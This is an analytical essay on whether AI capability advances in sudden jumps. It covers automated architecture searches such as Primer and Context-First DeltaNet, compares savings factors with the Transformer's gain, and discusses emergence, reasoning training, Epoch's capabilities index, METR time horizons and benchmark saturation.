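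A small increase in loss can also accompany a large drop in accuracy. One change replaced softmax, which makes each token's attention weights add up to one, with a function that does not. The resulting model's loss was only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its average accuracy was 16 points lower. A scaling test therefore has to compare task scores as well as losses.

### The Evolved Transformer and Primer

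Automated search has produced two Transformer variants that researchers later tested at larger sizes. The first, the Evolved Transformer of 2019, came from an evolutionary search that started with copies of the original Transformer. It combines attention with convolutions, small filters that blend neighboring tokens. In the trial by Fedus and colleagues, its final loss was 1.863, worse than the ordinary Transformer's 1.838. It needed 11% less arithmetic but ran 12% slower. The difference in loss is unlikely to be due to luck, because the Evolved Transformer also did worse across five short runs of each design, by several times the spread between random seeds.

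Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten architectures at several sizes. Their results for the Evolved Transformer look like a real case of crossing curves:

| Size | Transformer: parameters | Loss | Evolved Transformer: parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16M | 2.47 | 19M | 2.45 |
| Small | 60M | 2.02 | 79M | 2.04 |
| Base | 223M | 1.75 | 218M | 1.79 |
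| Large | 738M | 1.61 | 1.0B | 1.62 |
| XL | 2.9B | 1.49 | 2.2B | 1.55 |

Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the comparison does not hold compute equal. At the smallest size, the Evolved Transformer's lead of 0.02 may come from its extra parameters. At the largest size, it had fewer parameters, but it trailed by 0.06 despite using 12% more arithmetic.

The ordinary Transformer improved fastest of the ten architectures as compute increased, though others beat it at particular sizes. Its loss fell by 8% between the base and large sizes, while the loss of Performer, an early form of linear attention, fell by only 3%. Performer is older than the designs that ASI-Arch competed with, but its result shows that linear attention can fall behind as models grow.

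Primer, an architecture found by an evolutionary search at Google, did better (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021). The search assembled designs from basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Random search had little chance of success, because 78% of random programs the same length as a Transformer broke down within five minutes of training. The team started from copies of the Transformer, tried about 25,000 designs at roughly 35 million parameters, and retrained the top 100 before choosing a winner.

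Two changes account for most of Primer's advantage. One squares the output of ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The other adds a convolution three tokens wide inside the attention operation. A third change, a much wider layer after attention, helped greatly at 35 million parameters but less in larger models, so the team left it out of the recommended version.

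So and colleagues fitted power laws to models with 23 million to 385 million parameters. The lines for Primer and the ordinary Transformer were roughly parallel, which implies a constant savings factor. How large it is depends on the baseline and on how long the models train. At 537 million parameters, the team measured the computing time needed to reach two levels of perplexity:

| Target perplexity | Original Transformer | Transformer with later human improvements | Primer |
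|---|---|---|---|
| 13.25 | 15,700 hours | 4,600 hours | 3,800 hours |
| 12.69 | not reached | 16,500 hours | 8,300 hours |

Primer's headline saving, a factor of 4.2, comes from the comparison with the original Transformer. Against the improved Transformer, the factor is 1.2 at the first target and 2.0 at the second. The second is larger partly because a model of fixed size improves more and more slowly as it trains, so the baseline needs a lot of extra time to make the last small gain. Anyone could therefore inflate a savings factor by training the baseline longer than necessary, as So and colleagues point out.

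At 1.9 billion parameters, Primer matched a Transformer trained with three times as much compute. It did better on five of 27 language tasks, worse on one and about the same on the rest. But that Transformer lacked most of the later human-designed improvements, so the factor of three probably overstates Primer's advantage. In the 2026 tests by Zhao and colleagues, the squared ReLU on its own beat the baseline by 0.5 points at 1.2 billion parameters, too little to pass the strict threshold, and by 0.9 points at 3 billion.

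### The Transformer as a precedent

The Transformer is the best-known example of a large gain from architecture. It replaced the LSTM, the leading type of recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) measured how much all improvements in training methods contributed to progress between 2012 and 2023. They collected results for 231 language models and fitted a formula in which parameters and training text both become more effective by a constant percentage each year. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Increases in compute contributed more to progress than better methods did.

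This rate makes it possible to express a savings factor s as time:

time = 8.4 months × log₂(s).

Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 to 46, equivalent to 1.1 to 3.9 years of progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attribute to Ho and colleagues a figure of 60, which is outside that range.

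Gundlach and colleagues also measured the difference directly by training LSTMs and Transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The Transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At the compute levels of 2017, the factor was about 77, equivalent to 4.4 years of progress.

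A likely reason is that attention keeps every earlier token available, so a larger Transformer can make better use of the earlier text. An LSTM has to compress the same text into a fixed-size memory, which loses some details that a larger network could have used. The Transformer also processes all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits graphics processors, but a count of arithmetic operations doesn't reflect this benefit.

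Most of the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested worked equally well at every size. When they removed four components added since 2017, the Transformer's scaling line shifted but kept about the same slope. Improvements also overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from all the changes they studied gives a combined factor of 21.7 over the LSTM, but the measured factor was 7.9. If a search finds ten small improvements, their combined gain may therefore be much smaller than the product of their separate gains.

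Whether the Transformer counts as a jump depends on the rate of progress it is measured against. At one halving every 8.4 months, even a 77-fold gain falls well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but that rate includes the Transformer's own contribution. Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM by 2023, of which the move to the Transformer supplies a factor of 352. The remaining factor of 9.5 took about six years, or one halving every 22 months. At that rate, a 77-fold gain equals more than eleven years of progress. This comparison is imperfect too, since it uses progress made after the Transformer as a substitute for the earlier trend.

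On a graph of capability over time, the Transformer would probably look more like a change of slope than a jump. Its advantage was modest in small models and grew with compute budgets, which rose about fourfold each year for notable models. The existing data can't show which it was. Ho and colleagues' formula assumes steady progress, and versions that let the slopes change fitted the data almost equally well. The factor of 352 is also an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters.

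If an automated search found a design with the same property, the design's first results might therefore look unimpressive. How fast its performance improves across several model sizes would be better evidence of its importance than its lead at any one size.

### Sixteen agents and Context-First DeltaNet

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful test than ASI-Arch's. The search used sixteen copies of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, each with a profile of about 2,000 words for a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or data compression for streams. It started from GDN2, a 2026 refinement of Gated DeltaNet.

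The search ran for 80 rounds. In each, one agent proposed a design, two others reviewed it, and another wrote the code. Sixty-three designs got past these steps. The program trained each of them at 150 million parameters and scored it on language modeling, common-sense reasoning and retrieval (finding a fact planted earlier in a text). Agents whose ideas had recently improved on the best design got more turns, with some turns reserved for agents that had had few.

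The winner was Context-First DeltaNet. GDN2 keeps its summary of the text in a matrix and corrects the matrix after each token. Context-First DeltaNet adds a vector that contributes the same information for every query. It corrects the vector first, then uses the matrix to correct the remaining error. Three agents developed the main parts of this idea, and a fourth reversed the order of the corrections after a version that corrected the matrix first did worse at retrieval.

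Liu and colleagues then trained the design at 1.3 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues had trained every design on 15 billion tokens, but Liu's team gave each design the same amount of compute instead. Gated DeltaNet therefore trained on 100 billion tokens, while GDN2 and Context-First DeltaNet, which use more compute per token, trained on about 87 billion.

| Measure | GDN2, 150M | Context-First, 150M | GDN2, 1.3B | Context-First, 1.3B |
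|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA, a last-word test | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense accuracy (%) | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
| Retrieval of planted facts (%) | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |
| Retrieval from real documents (%) | not tested | not tested | 32.52 | 33.41 |

Context-First DeltaNet scores best on all five measures at the larger size, but most of its leads are small and come from a single seed. Its common-sense accuracy is 1.88 points higher than GDN2's, and 0.81 of those points come from BoolQ, the yes-or-no test that inflated ASI-Arch's results. GDN2 scored six points lower on BoolQ at 1.3 billion parameters than at 150 million. It was also the weakest of the three earlier designs on common sense at the larger size, and Context-First DeltaNet leads the strongest by only 0.63 points.

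The new design's lead over GDN2 in retrieval shrank at each stage of testing. During the search, the new design scored 50% and GDN2 29%, a lead of 21 points. That test supplied the start of each answer and checked whether the model continued it correctly. When the models had to write the whole answer, the lead fell to four points, and at 1.3 billion parameters it was 0.4 points. On the simplest task with texts of about 4,000 tokens, the small model scored 98% in the search test and 1% when it had to write the whole answer, so the search had partly optimized for continuing answers that were already started.

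Perplexity gives the best estimate of the savings factor. GDN2's larger run used nearly 50 times as much compute as its smaller one, so its two results give a rough rate at which perplexity improves with compute. At that rate, the new design's lead on Wikipedia text is equivalent to about 17% more compute at the small size and 10% at the large size. On LAMBADA it is equivalent to 12% and 4%. The advantage may be shrinking, but GDN2's improvement probably slows with scale, which would make the estimated savings at the larger size too low. Results at a third size would help settle this.

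The next table converts these savings to time at Ho and colleagues' rate.

| Comparison | Savings factor | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer over LSTM, estimate by Ho and colleagues | 3 to 46 | 1.1 to 3.9 years |
| Transformer over LSTM, at 2017 compute, by Gundlach and colleagues | 77 | 4.4 years |
| Primer over the improved Transformer | 1.2 to 2.0 | 2 to 8 months |
| Context-First DeltaNet over GDN2 | 1.04 to 1.17 | 2 weeks to 2 months |

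By this measure, Context-First DeltaNet is a useful step but far from a jump. The conversion is rough because linear attention may be advancing at a different rate from language models as a whole.

Liu and colleagues also removed parts of their system to see which mattered. They scored each design by its average improvement over GDN2 on the three search tests, scaled by how much each test normally varies. The best design scored 1.04 with the full system, 0.76 when the agents took turns equally, 0.56 when they kept no private notes and 0.54 without the profiles. The ranking is plausible, but each version ran only once, and each score is the highest of more than 60, so luck may explain some of the difference.

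Other recent searches organize the work differently. According to Liu and colleagues, AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design, two systems by Pepe and colleagues (2026), pool designs from agents that search independently. Nvidia's Jet-Nemotron (2025) avoids most of the compute needed for training by starting from a language model that is already trained. The search is used to choose which attention layers to keep and which to replace with linear attention, while the weights of the layers in between stay fixed. Nvidia reported that a model with 2 billion parameters matched the accuracy of similar-sized models and generated text up to 53.6 times as fast. That figure applies to very long texts, where ordinary attention is slowest. The gain is in the efficiency of running the model, and people designed the new linear-attention block themselves.

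### What has reached working systems

The clearest practical gains from AI-led search have come outside architecture. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for assigning jobs to the machines in its data centers, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. AlphaEvolve also made one kernel, a low-level routine for multiplying matrices, 23% faster, which cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main language model, by 1%.

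A faster kernel is much easier to adopt than a new architecture. It has to produce the same results as the old kernel, so engineers can check it directly and use it at once in a model of any size. A new architecture changes what the model computes, so its developers have to train a large model before they know whether it works.

Large language models use a few components that were found by automated search. One is Swish, an activation function that Google researchers found this way in 2017. It is part of SwiGLU, which the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models use. But people had already proposed nearly the same function, and Swish may add little. In the trial by Fedus and colleagues, Swish alone gave a loss of 1.847, slightly worse than the baseline's 1.838. SwiGLU reached 1.789, but the same design with a human-made function in place of Swish reached 1.792, so nearly all of the gain came from adding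 a gate, which was a human idea.

Primer's squared ReLU is a better example. Nvidia used it in Nemotron-4 340B, a 340-billion-parameter model released in 2024. Google's paper on PaLM lists SwiGLU as that model's activation function, although Zhao and colleagues write that PaLM also adopted squared ReLU.

Adopting one function is a much smaller step than building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, on a complete AI-designed architecture. The Primer, ASI-Arch and Context-First DeltaNet teams don't name a frontier model built this way. This is weak evidence that none exists, because leading developers publish little about their designs. For example, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the architecture, model size and training compute.

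A company would have good reason to keep secret a better architecture it found with AI, and little reason to publish a failed search. Outsiders can test how well the finished model performs, but performance also depends on data, compute and later training. If the company releases the model's weights, anyone can inspect the architecture, but this doesn't show whether a person or a program proposed it.

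## Testing whether general-purpose AI improves in jumps

Outsiders' tests of released models show many apparent leaps. On several benchmarks, language models have gone from failing almost every question to answering most of them correctly within a year. Some of these leaps come from how the tests are scored.

### How scoring exaggerates suddenness

Suppose a task takes ten steps and one wrong step ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^10.

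| Accuracy per step | Correct steps out of ten | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7.0 | 3% |
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

When a task requires ten correct steps, raising accuracy per step from 80% to 95% raises the success rate from 11% to 60%. A test that gave credit for each step would show a modest gain, from an average of 8 points to 9.5. Small tests can also make progress look sudden. A model that can complete one task in a thousand will score zero on a test of 100 tasks about 90% of the time, so its early progress usually doesn't show.

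*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The paper also reports that on several tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already falling at model sizes where the scores were still near chance.

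Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) based an objection on that kind of evidence in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the sudden rise became gradual. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. They also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly just by scoring them with a harsher metric.

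Wei replied in a blog post that the harsh metric is often the one people care about, since a sum that is nearly right is still wrong. This is a fair point about usefulness, but it doesn't show that jumps are unpredictable. Someone who had measured the per-step accuracy in the table above could have forecast the rise from 11% to 60%. Such forecasts are hard in practice because real tasks rarely divide into steps that a tester can score separately, and a model that makes one mistake is often more likely to make the next.

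### Transitions that survive a change of metric

Some sudden changes remain even when performance is measured with smooth metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models of different sizes at the same training loss. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, and then began to improve. The threshold remained when they used a metric that gives partial credit for assigning some probability to the right answer.

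A clearer case happens within a single training run. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found that small language models with at least two layers form, over a short stretch early in training, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. As the mechanism forms, the model rapidly gets better at using earlier text, and a bump appears in the loss curve.

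Random seeds can also produce a jump. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained many copies of small models that differed only in their seeds. On tasks such as adding numbers longer than those in training, the copies fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. Larger models were more likely to land in the first group. Suppose the chance of success rises from 20% to 40% to 60% across three model sizes. The average over many seeds then improves steadily, but a team that trains one model per size may see two failures followed by a success and report a breakthrough. Developers of the largest models can rarely afford more than one full training run, so they would see results like that team's rather than the average.

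These jumps are real, but each is in one skill. A general-purpose model has thousands of skills, and if the jumps come at different times, its overall ability can still rise smoothly.

### The first reasoning models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines nearly 40 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. For each benchmark it fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's ability θ to its expected score. In its simplest form this is

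expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply the score rises. Models that took some of the same tests link the old benchmarks to the new ones, much as shared opponents link chess players who never met. The units are arbitrary. As Globaia, a site that charts the index, explains, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models carry meaning.

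The best candidate for a jump on this index came on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Such models write out a long chain of working before they answer. The data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* give the scores needed to size the jump by the method used for AlphaGo. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.0 in June 2024, a rate of 3.3 points a year. The expected record on o1-preview's release date was therefore 130.8. Its actual score was 135.2:

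(135.2 − 130.8) / 3.3 = 1.4 years, before rounding.

The smaller o1-mini scored higher, at 136.4, and was 1.7 years early. Epoch's September 2026 edition refits every score, which puts GPT-4 at 126.2 and o1-preview at 135.8 and changes the two jumps to 1.7 and 2.0 years.

AI Impacts counts an advance as a jump if it comes at least ten years earlier than the past trend predicted. AlphaGo was three to eight years early. To arrive ten years early, o1-preview would have needed a score of about 164, which no model reached until September 2026.

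The estimate is uncertain even if the trend is accepted. Epoch's 90% interval for o1-preview runs from 132.2 to 139.3, which alone puts the estimate anywhere from half a year to almost three years. GPT-4's interval is wider, from 120.8 to 130.1. If its true score is at the top of that range, there was no progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a jump cannot be measured against a rate of zero.

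### How reasoning training works

OpenAI has not published the full recipe for o1. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The core is reinforcement learning, much like the training of Zoph and Le's controller, on questions with answers that a program can check. The model answers one question several times, writing out its reasoning, and each answer earns a reward, r, mainly for being correct. Zoph and Le compared each reward with a running average of earlier ones, while DeepSeek compares it with the rewards for the other answers to the same question:

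A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training then makes the tokens in answers with a positive A more likely and those in the other answers less likely.

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage (A) of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. This training doesn't require human-written examples of reasoning. An experimental version of the model trained this way without them went from 15.6% to 71.0% on a mathematics competition for American high-school students.

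DeepSeek's models also come close to a controlled test of reasoning training, because the company built DeepSeek-R1 on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3. V3 has 133.1 points in Epoch AI's table, and R1, released less than a month later, has 139.7. The 6.6-point gain equals about a year of progress at the rate of models without reasoning training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that R1's extra training used about 18% as much compute as V3's entire training.

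This kind of gain is large for the resources it requires, but several things keep it well short of ten years. If all 16 answers are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Reasoning training therefore depends on abilities the model already has, at least in a weak form. It also works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, while the index covers other subjects as well. Part of the gain comes from the extra compute a reasoning model uses on each answer, so the comparison between o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the same flaw as a Go tournament between programs running on different machines.

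Reasoning training raised the rate of progress more than it improved any one model. Developers could now increase both the compute spent on this training and the length of the reasoning, and both started low. DeepSeek could have doubled R1's extra training twice before it cost as much as training the base model. OpenAI's o1 came three months after o1-mini and scored 6.0 points higher, and o3 added another 4.4 points by April 2025.

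Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures: the ECI, a mathematics index, the time horizon (described below) and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then progressed two to three times as fast as other models. WeirdML showed no acceleration. On it, models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting developers have not trained for. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

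The faster rate may not last, because once reasoning training takes a large share of a developer's compute, it can grow only as fast as the developer's total compute.

### Moving the start of the trend

As with Go, the size of the jump depends on which earlier years are included. The next table uses Epoch's earlier edition, which goes back to 2021, and is based on a straight line from each starting model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

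| First model in the trend | Old rate (points a year) | o1-preview early by | o1-mini early by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLaM, December 2021 | 8.3 | 0.4 years | 0.5 years |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 5.0 | 0.8 years | 1.1 years |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.3 | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 11.2 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years |

No row reaches two years. The window that starts with GPT-4 gives the largest jump because GPT-4 was far ahead and the record then barely moved for a year. The window that starts in 2024 leaves out that year but has less than four months of data. The longest window is probably the fairest, although its scores from before 2023 come from few benchmarks and have wide intervals.

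It is not certain that there was a jump. When Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that had to meet, the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year at a bend in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, o1-preview. The 90% interval for the bend ran from March 2023 to August 2024, so it also ended before that release. In the September 2026 edition, Epoch fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, without requiring them to meet, and found slopes of 14 and 6 points a year. On the day o1-preview was released, the gap between the lines was 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the older rate. The two lines cross in early February 2024 if extended backwards. Lines that have to meet can fit the high scores of late 2024 only by bending earlier, which is roughly what happened in the first fit.

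Epoch AI compared eight such curves by fitting each to the earlier data and checking how well it predicted the following months. A model made of two separate lines did best on the three measures that accelerated, but some smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it jumped.

Among models without reasoning training, the record rose by 0.3 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11.1 points over the next twelve months, to GPT-4.5. Epoch's average of 6 points a year for these models hides the change in pace because it combines the two periods. Something other than reasoning training must have sped up the field in early 2024, and the slope for reasoning models, 14 points a year, is about a quarter steeper than the rate in the twelve months that followed Claude 3 Opus.

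### The models of 2026 against the newer trend

A model from 2026 could have jumped above the faster trend. Epoch's line can't fully test this, since it includes records up to June 2026. A straight line through only the nine record scores from September 2024 to December 2025 rises by 13.1 points a year and gives these predictions:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Score | Predicted | Early by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
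| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February | 156.2 | 156.2 | 0 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | 158.6 | 157.2 | 1.2 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 159.0 | 2.5 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 160.7 | 1.7 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 166 | 163.8 | 2.1 months |

Astra's score comes from Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Lee gives GPT-5.6 Sol 162 points, compared with 161.1 in Epoch's earlier table, so about a point of Astra's lead may come from a refit. Without that point, Astra was one month early.

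None of these models was a sudden jump in capability. Progress in 2026 has been slightly faster than in the previous 15 months, and no model in Epoch's table beat Claude Fable 5 between June and the end of August. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says the clearest possible sign of further acceleration would be benchmark results that curve upward. A lead of one or two months is weak evidence of acceleration if it doesn't keep growing.

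Newer models have since taken the record. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists the two models in its title as the top models on the index. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. For that date, Epoch's trend predicts a record of about 168, with a 90% interval from 165 to 174. OpenAI's own comparisons look like ordinary progress. According to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (International Business Times UK, 2026), the new model scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

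### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures general ability in working time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has an AI system attempt the same tasks, and fits the system's success rate to the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))),

where t is the time the task takes a person and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is 50%, and h is the time horizon.

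Horizons grow by multiplication, so the trend has to be exponential. In METR's first set of tasks, as Epoch AI reproduces the results, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet one of 18.7. That is one doubling every 8.5 months. Extending this rate gives the figures in the fourth column:

| Model | Release | Horizon (minutes) | Old trend (minutes) | Early by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
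| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 | 23 | −0.1 years |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 | 30 | 0.3 years |
| o3 | April 2025 | 91 | 42 | 0.8 years |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 | 57 | 0.9 years |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 76 | 1.4 years |

The first reasoning model, o1-preview, was slightly behind the trend. Later models then moved further ahead of the trend for more than a year, as happens after a change of slope. On the ECI, however, o1-preview was well above the line through the same two earlier models. One possible reason is that long software tasks require a model to use tools and recover from its mistakes, and o1-preview's training may have helped less with these than with exam questions. Epoch AI did find signs of a jump across the three accelerating measures, including METR's revised task set, so the lack of a jump in the older data isn't conclusive.

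The new rate is uncertain. Between o1-preview and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 3.9 months. Five days before Opus 4.5, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a horizon of 162 minutes. Ending the trend at that model instead gives a doubling time of 5.0 months. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5's horizon runs from 109 minutes to more than 20 hours.

Long horizons are also sensitive to small improvements. If a model makes independent errors and gets each step right with probability p, it has a 50% chance of finishing a task with

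n = ln 0.5 / ln p

steps. That is 34 steps at 98% accuracy, 69 at 99% and about 690 at 99.9%. Each halving of the error rate doubles the horizon. A model that removed nine tenths of its remaining errors would look ten times as capable on this scale, though a test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point.

By 2026 the tasks had begun to be too easy to measure the best models well. METR said in May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. A model far above that level would be hard to distinguish from one just above it, so the measure can no longer reliably show a jump at the frontier.

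Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark tasks don't resemble real work, because benchmark designers favor clear-cut tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research work, where the length of task that AI could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. If he is right, even the change of slope may be smaller in ordinary work than on the benchmarks.

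### Why single benchmarks still leap

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, scores models by how efficiently they solve the puzzles compared with people. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. On the same day it scored 99.9% on another harness, with features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* leads with the higher figure, and most claims that the model "saturates" the test do the same.

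Changing the harness added 37 percentage points without changing the model's weights. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that rival developers have no access to that harness, so only the 62.7% score can be fairly compared with the scores of other companies' models. Astra may still be a jump on this benchmark, and the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, called it a "meaningful step change in frontier-model performance".

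On the way there, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In percentage points, the two steps from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 and from Opus 5 to Astra are about equal. On an S-shaped curve, however, the natural measure of progress is the odds, the score divided by what is missing from 100%. The odds rose 86-fold in the first step and only about fourfold in the second:

| Model | ECI | ARC-AGI-3 score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
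| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 30.2% | 0.43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 62.7% | 1.68 |

Measured this way, most of the improvement came before the model that made headlines. The score measures efficiency, so it only roughly behaves like a success rate, but the pattern is common. In the steep middle of the curve, a gain of a few ECI points produces a large change in the score. If the curve for ARC-AGI-3 ran exactly through the first and last models, each ECI point would multiply the odds by 1.7. A model at 161.6 would then score about 14%, half of Opus 5's score, so general ability explains only part of the rise. Developers may also have trained for this kind of puzzle once the benchmark was public.

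Epoch AI makes the same point about all the benchmarks in its index. Where the curve is steep, a small gain in ability raises the score a lot, and the test soon saturates. Designers of new benchmarks choose tasks that current models fail, so every new test starts at the flat bottom of its curve, before the steep part. With dozens of tests in use, there is nearly always one in its steep part and getting the news coverage.

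Comparing a model with its maker's earlier models can exaggerate a leap further. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* compares the 88% scored by Anthropic's Fable 5 with the less than 10% that the company's Opus 4.5 scored in early 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already reached about 75%, so Fable 5 raised the best score by 13 points, and the rest of Anthropic's gain brought it level with OpenAI.

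Even a single release can improve sharply on one test and not on others. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. The update gained 13.6 points on a coding benchmark and trailed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of business workflows. The robotics gain could matter a great deal to someone who builds robots, regardless of how much the average score changes.

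### What an index can hide

Averaging over many benchmarks filters out such leaps, but it can also hide a real jump in one subject, which would raise the overall score by much less than the subject's score. Jaeho Lee divides the ECI by subject and gives GPT-6 Astra 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167.

Scores on Epoch's index can change between editions. In the earlier edition, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by two points. In the later one, GPT-5.2 leads by a quarter of a point. Changes of this size equal several weeks of progress at the current rate. They can reverse the order of two models or erase a two-month lead, but they can't create or remove a ten-year jump. A more serious problem is that equal distances on the index are equal only under the statistical model Epoch uses to fit it. Another formula could stretch the upper part of the scale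 while keeping every AI model in the same order, which would change the slope and the size of any jump measured in years.

Saturation can instead make a jump look smaller than it is. If the best models already score close to 100% on most of the tests, a much better model can beat them by only a few answers, and some of the questions it misses may be faulty. The index would then underestimate its lead until Epoch added harder tests. Epoch's intervals show some of this uncertainty. The interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a width equal to nearly half a year of progress.

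There are also few independent observations. The trend for reasoning models is based on 13 record holders and the older one on ten, many from the same company and some variants of one model. In Epoch's test with resampled data, two connected lines did better than a single line in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on the criterion. This is good support for a change of slope but not proof. The agreement between the ECI and METR's horizons adds less evidence than it seems to, because both are weighted towards programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. A model can also lead the index and still fall short on real work. Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

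Finally, Epoch dates each model by its release, but the progress happens earlier. At 14 points a year, a company that held back its best model for six months and then released a successor could add seven points to the public record at once. That is more than o1-preview added, and it could happen without any jump inside the company. For example, Live Science reports that safety concerns led OpenAI to abandon its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the next Astra model the public received was GPT-6.2. Conversely, a company that made a sudden advance could release it in stages, starting with a smaller or restricted version, and the public record would show a smooth rise.

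## What AlphaGo was taken to show about later AI

Progress in general-purpose AI has sped up without a ten-year jump, but that doesn't rule out a sudden advance later. Researchers who expect one have often cited AlphaGo as a preview. Their opponents accept most of the facts about Go but dispute what follows from them.

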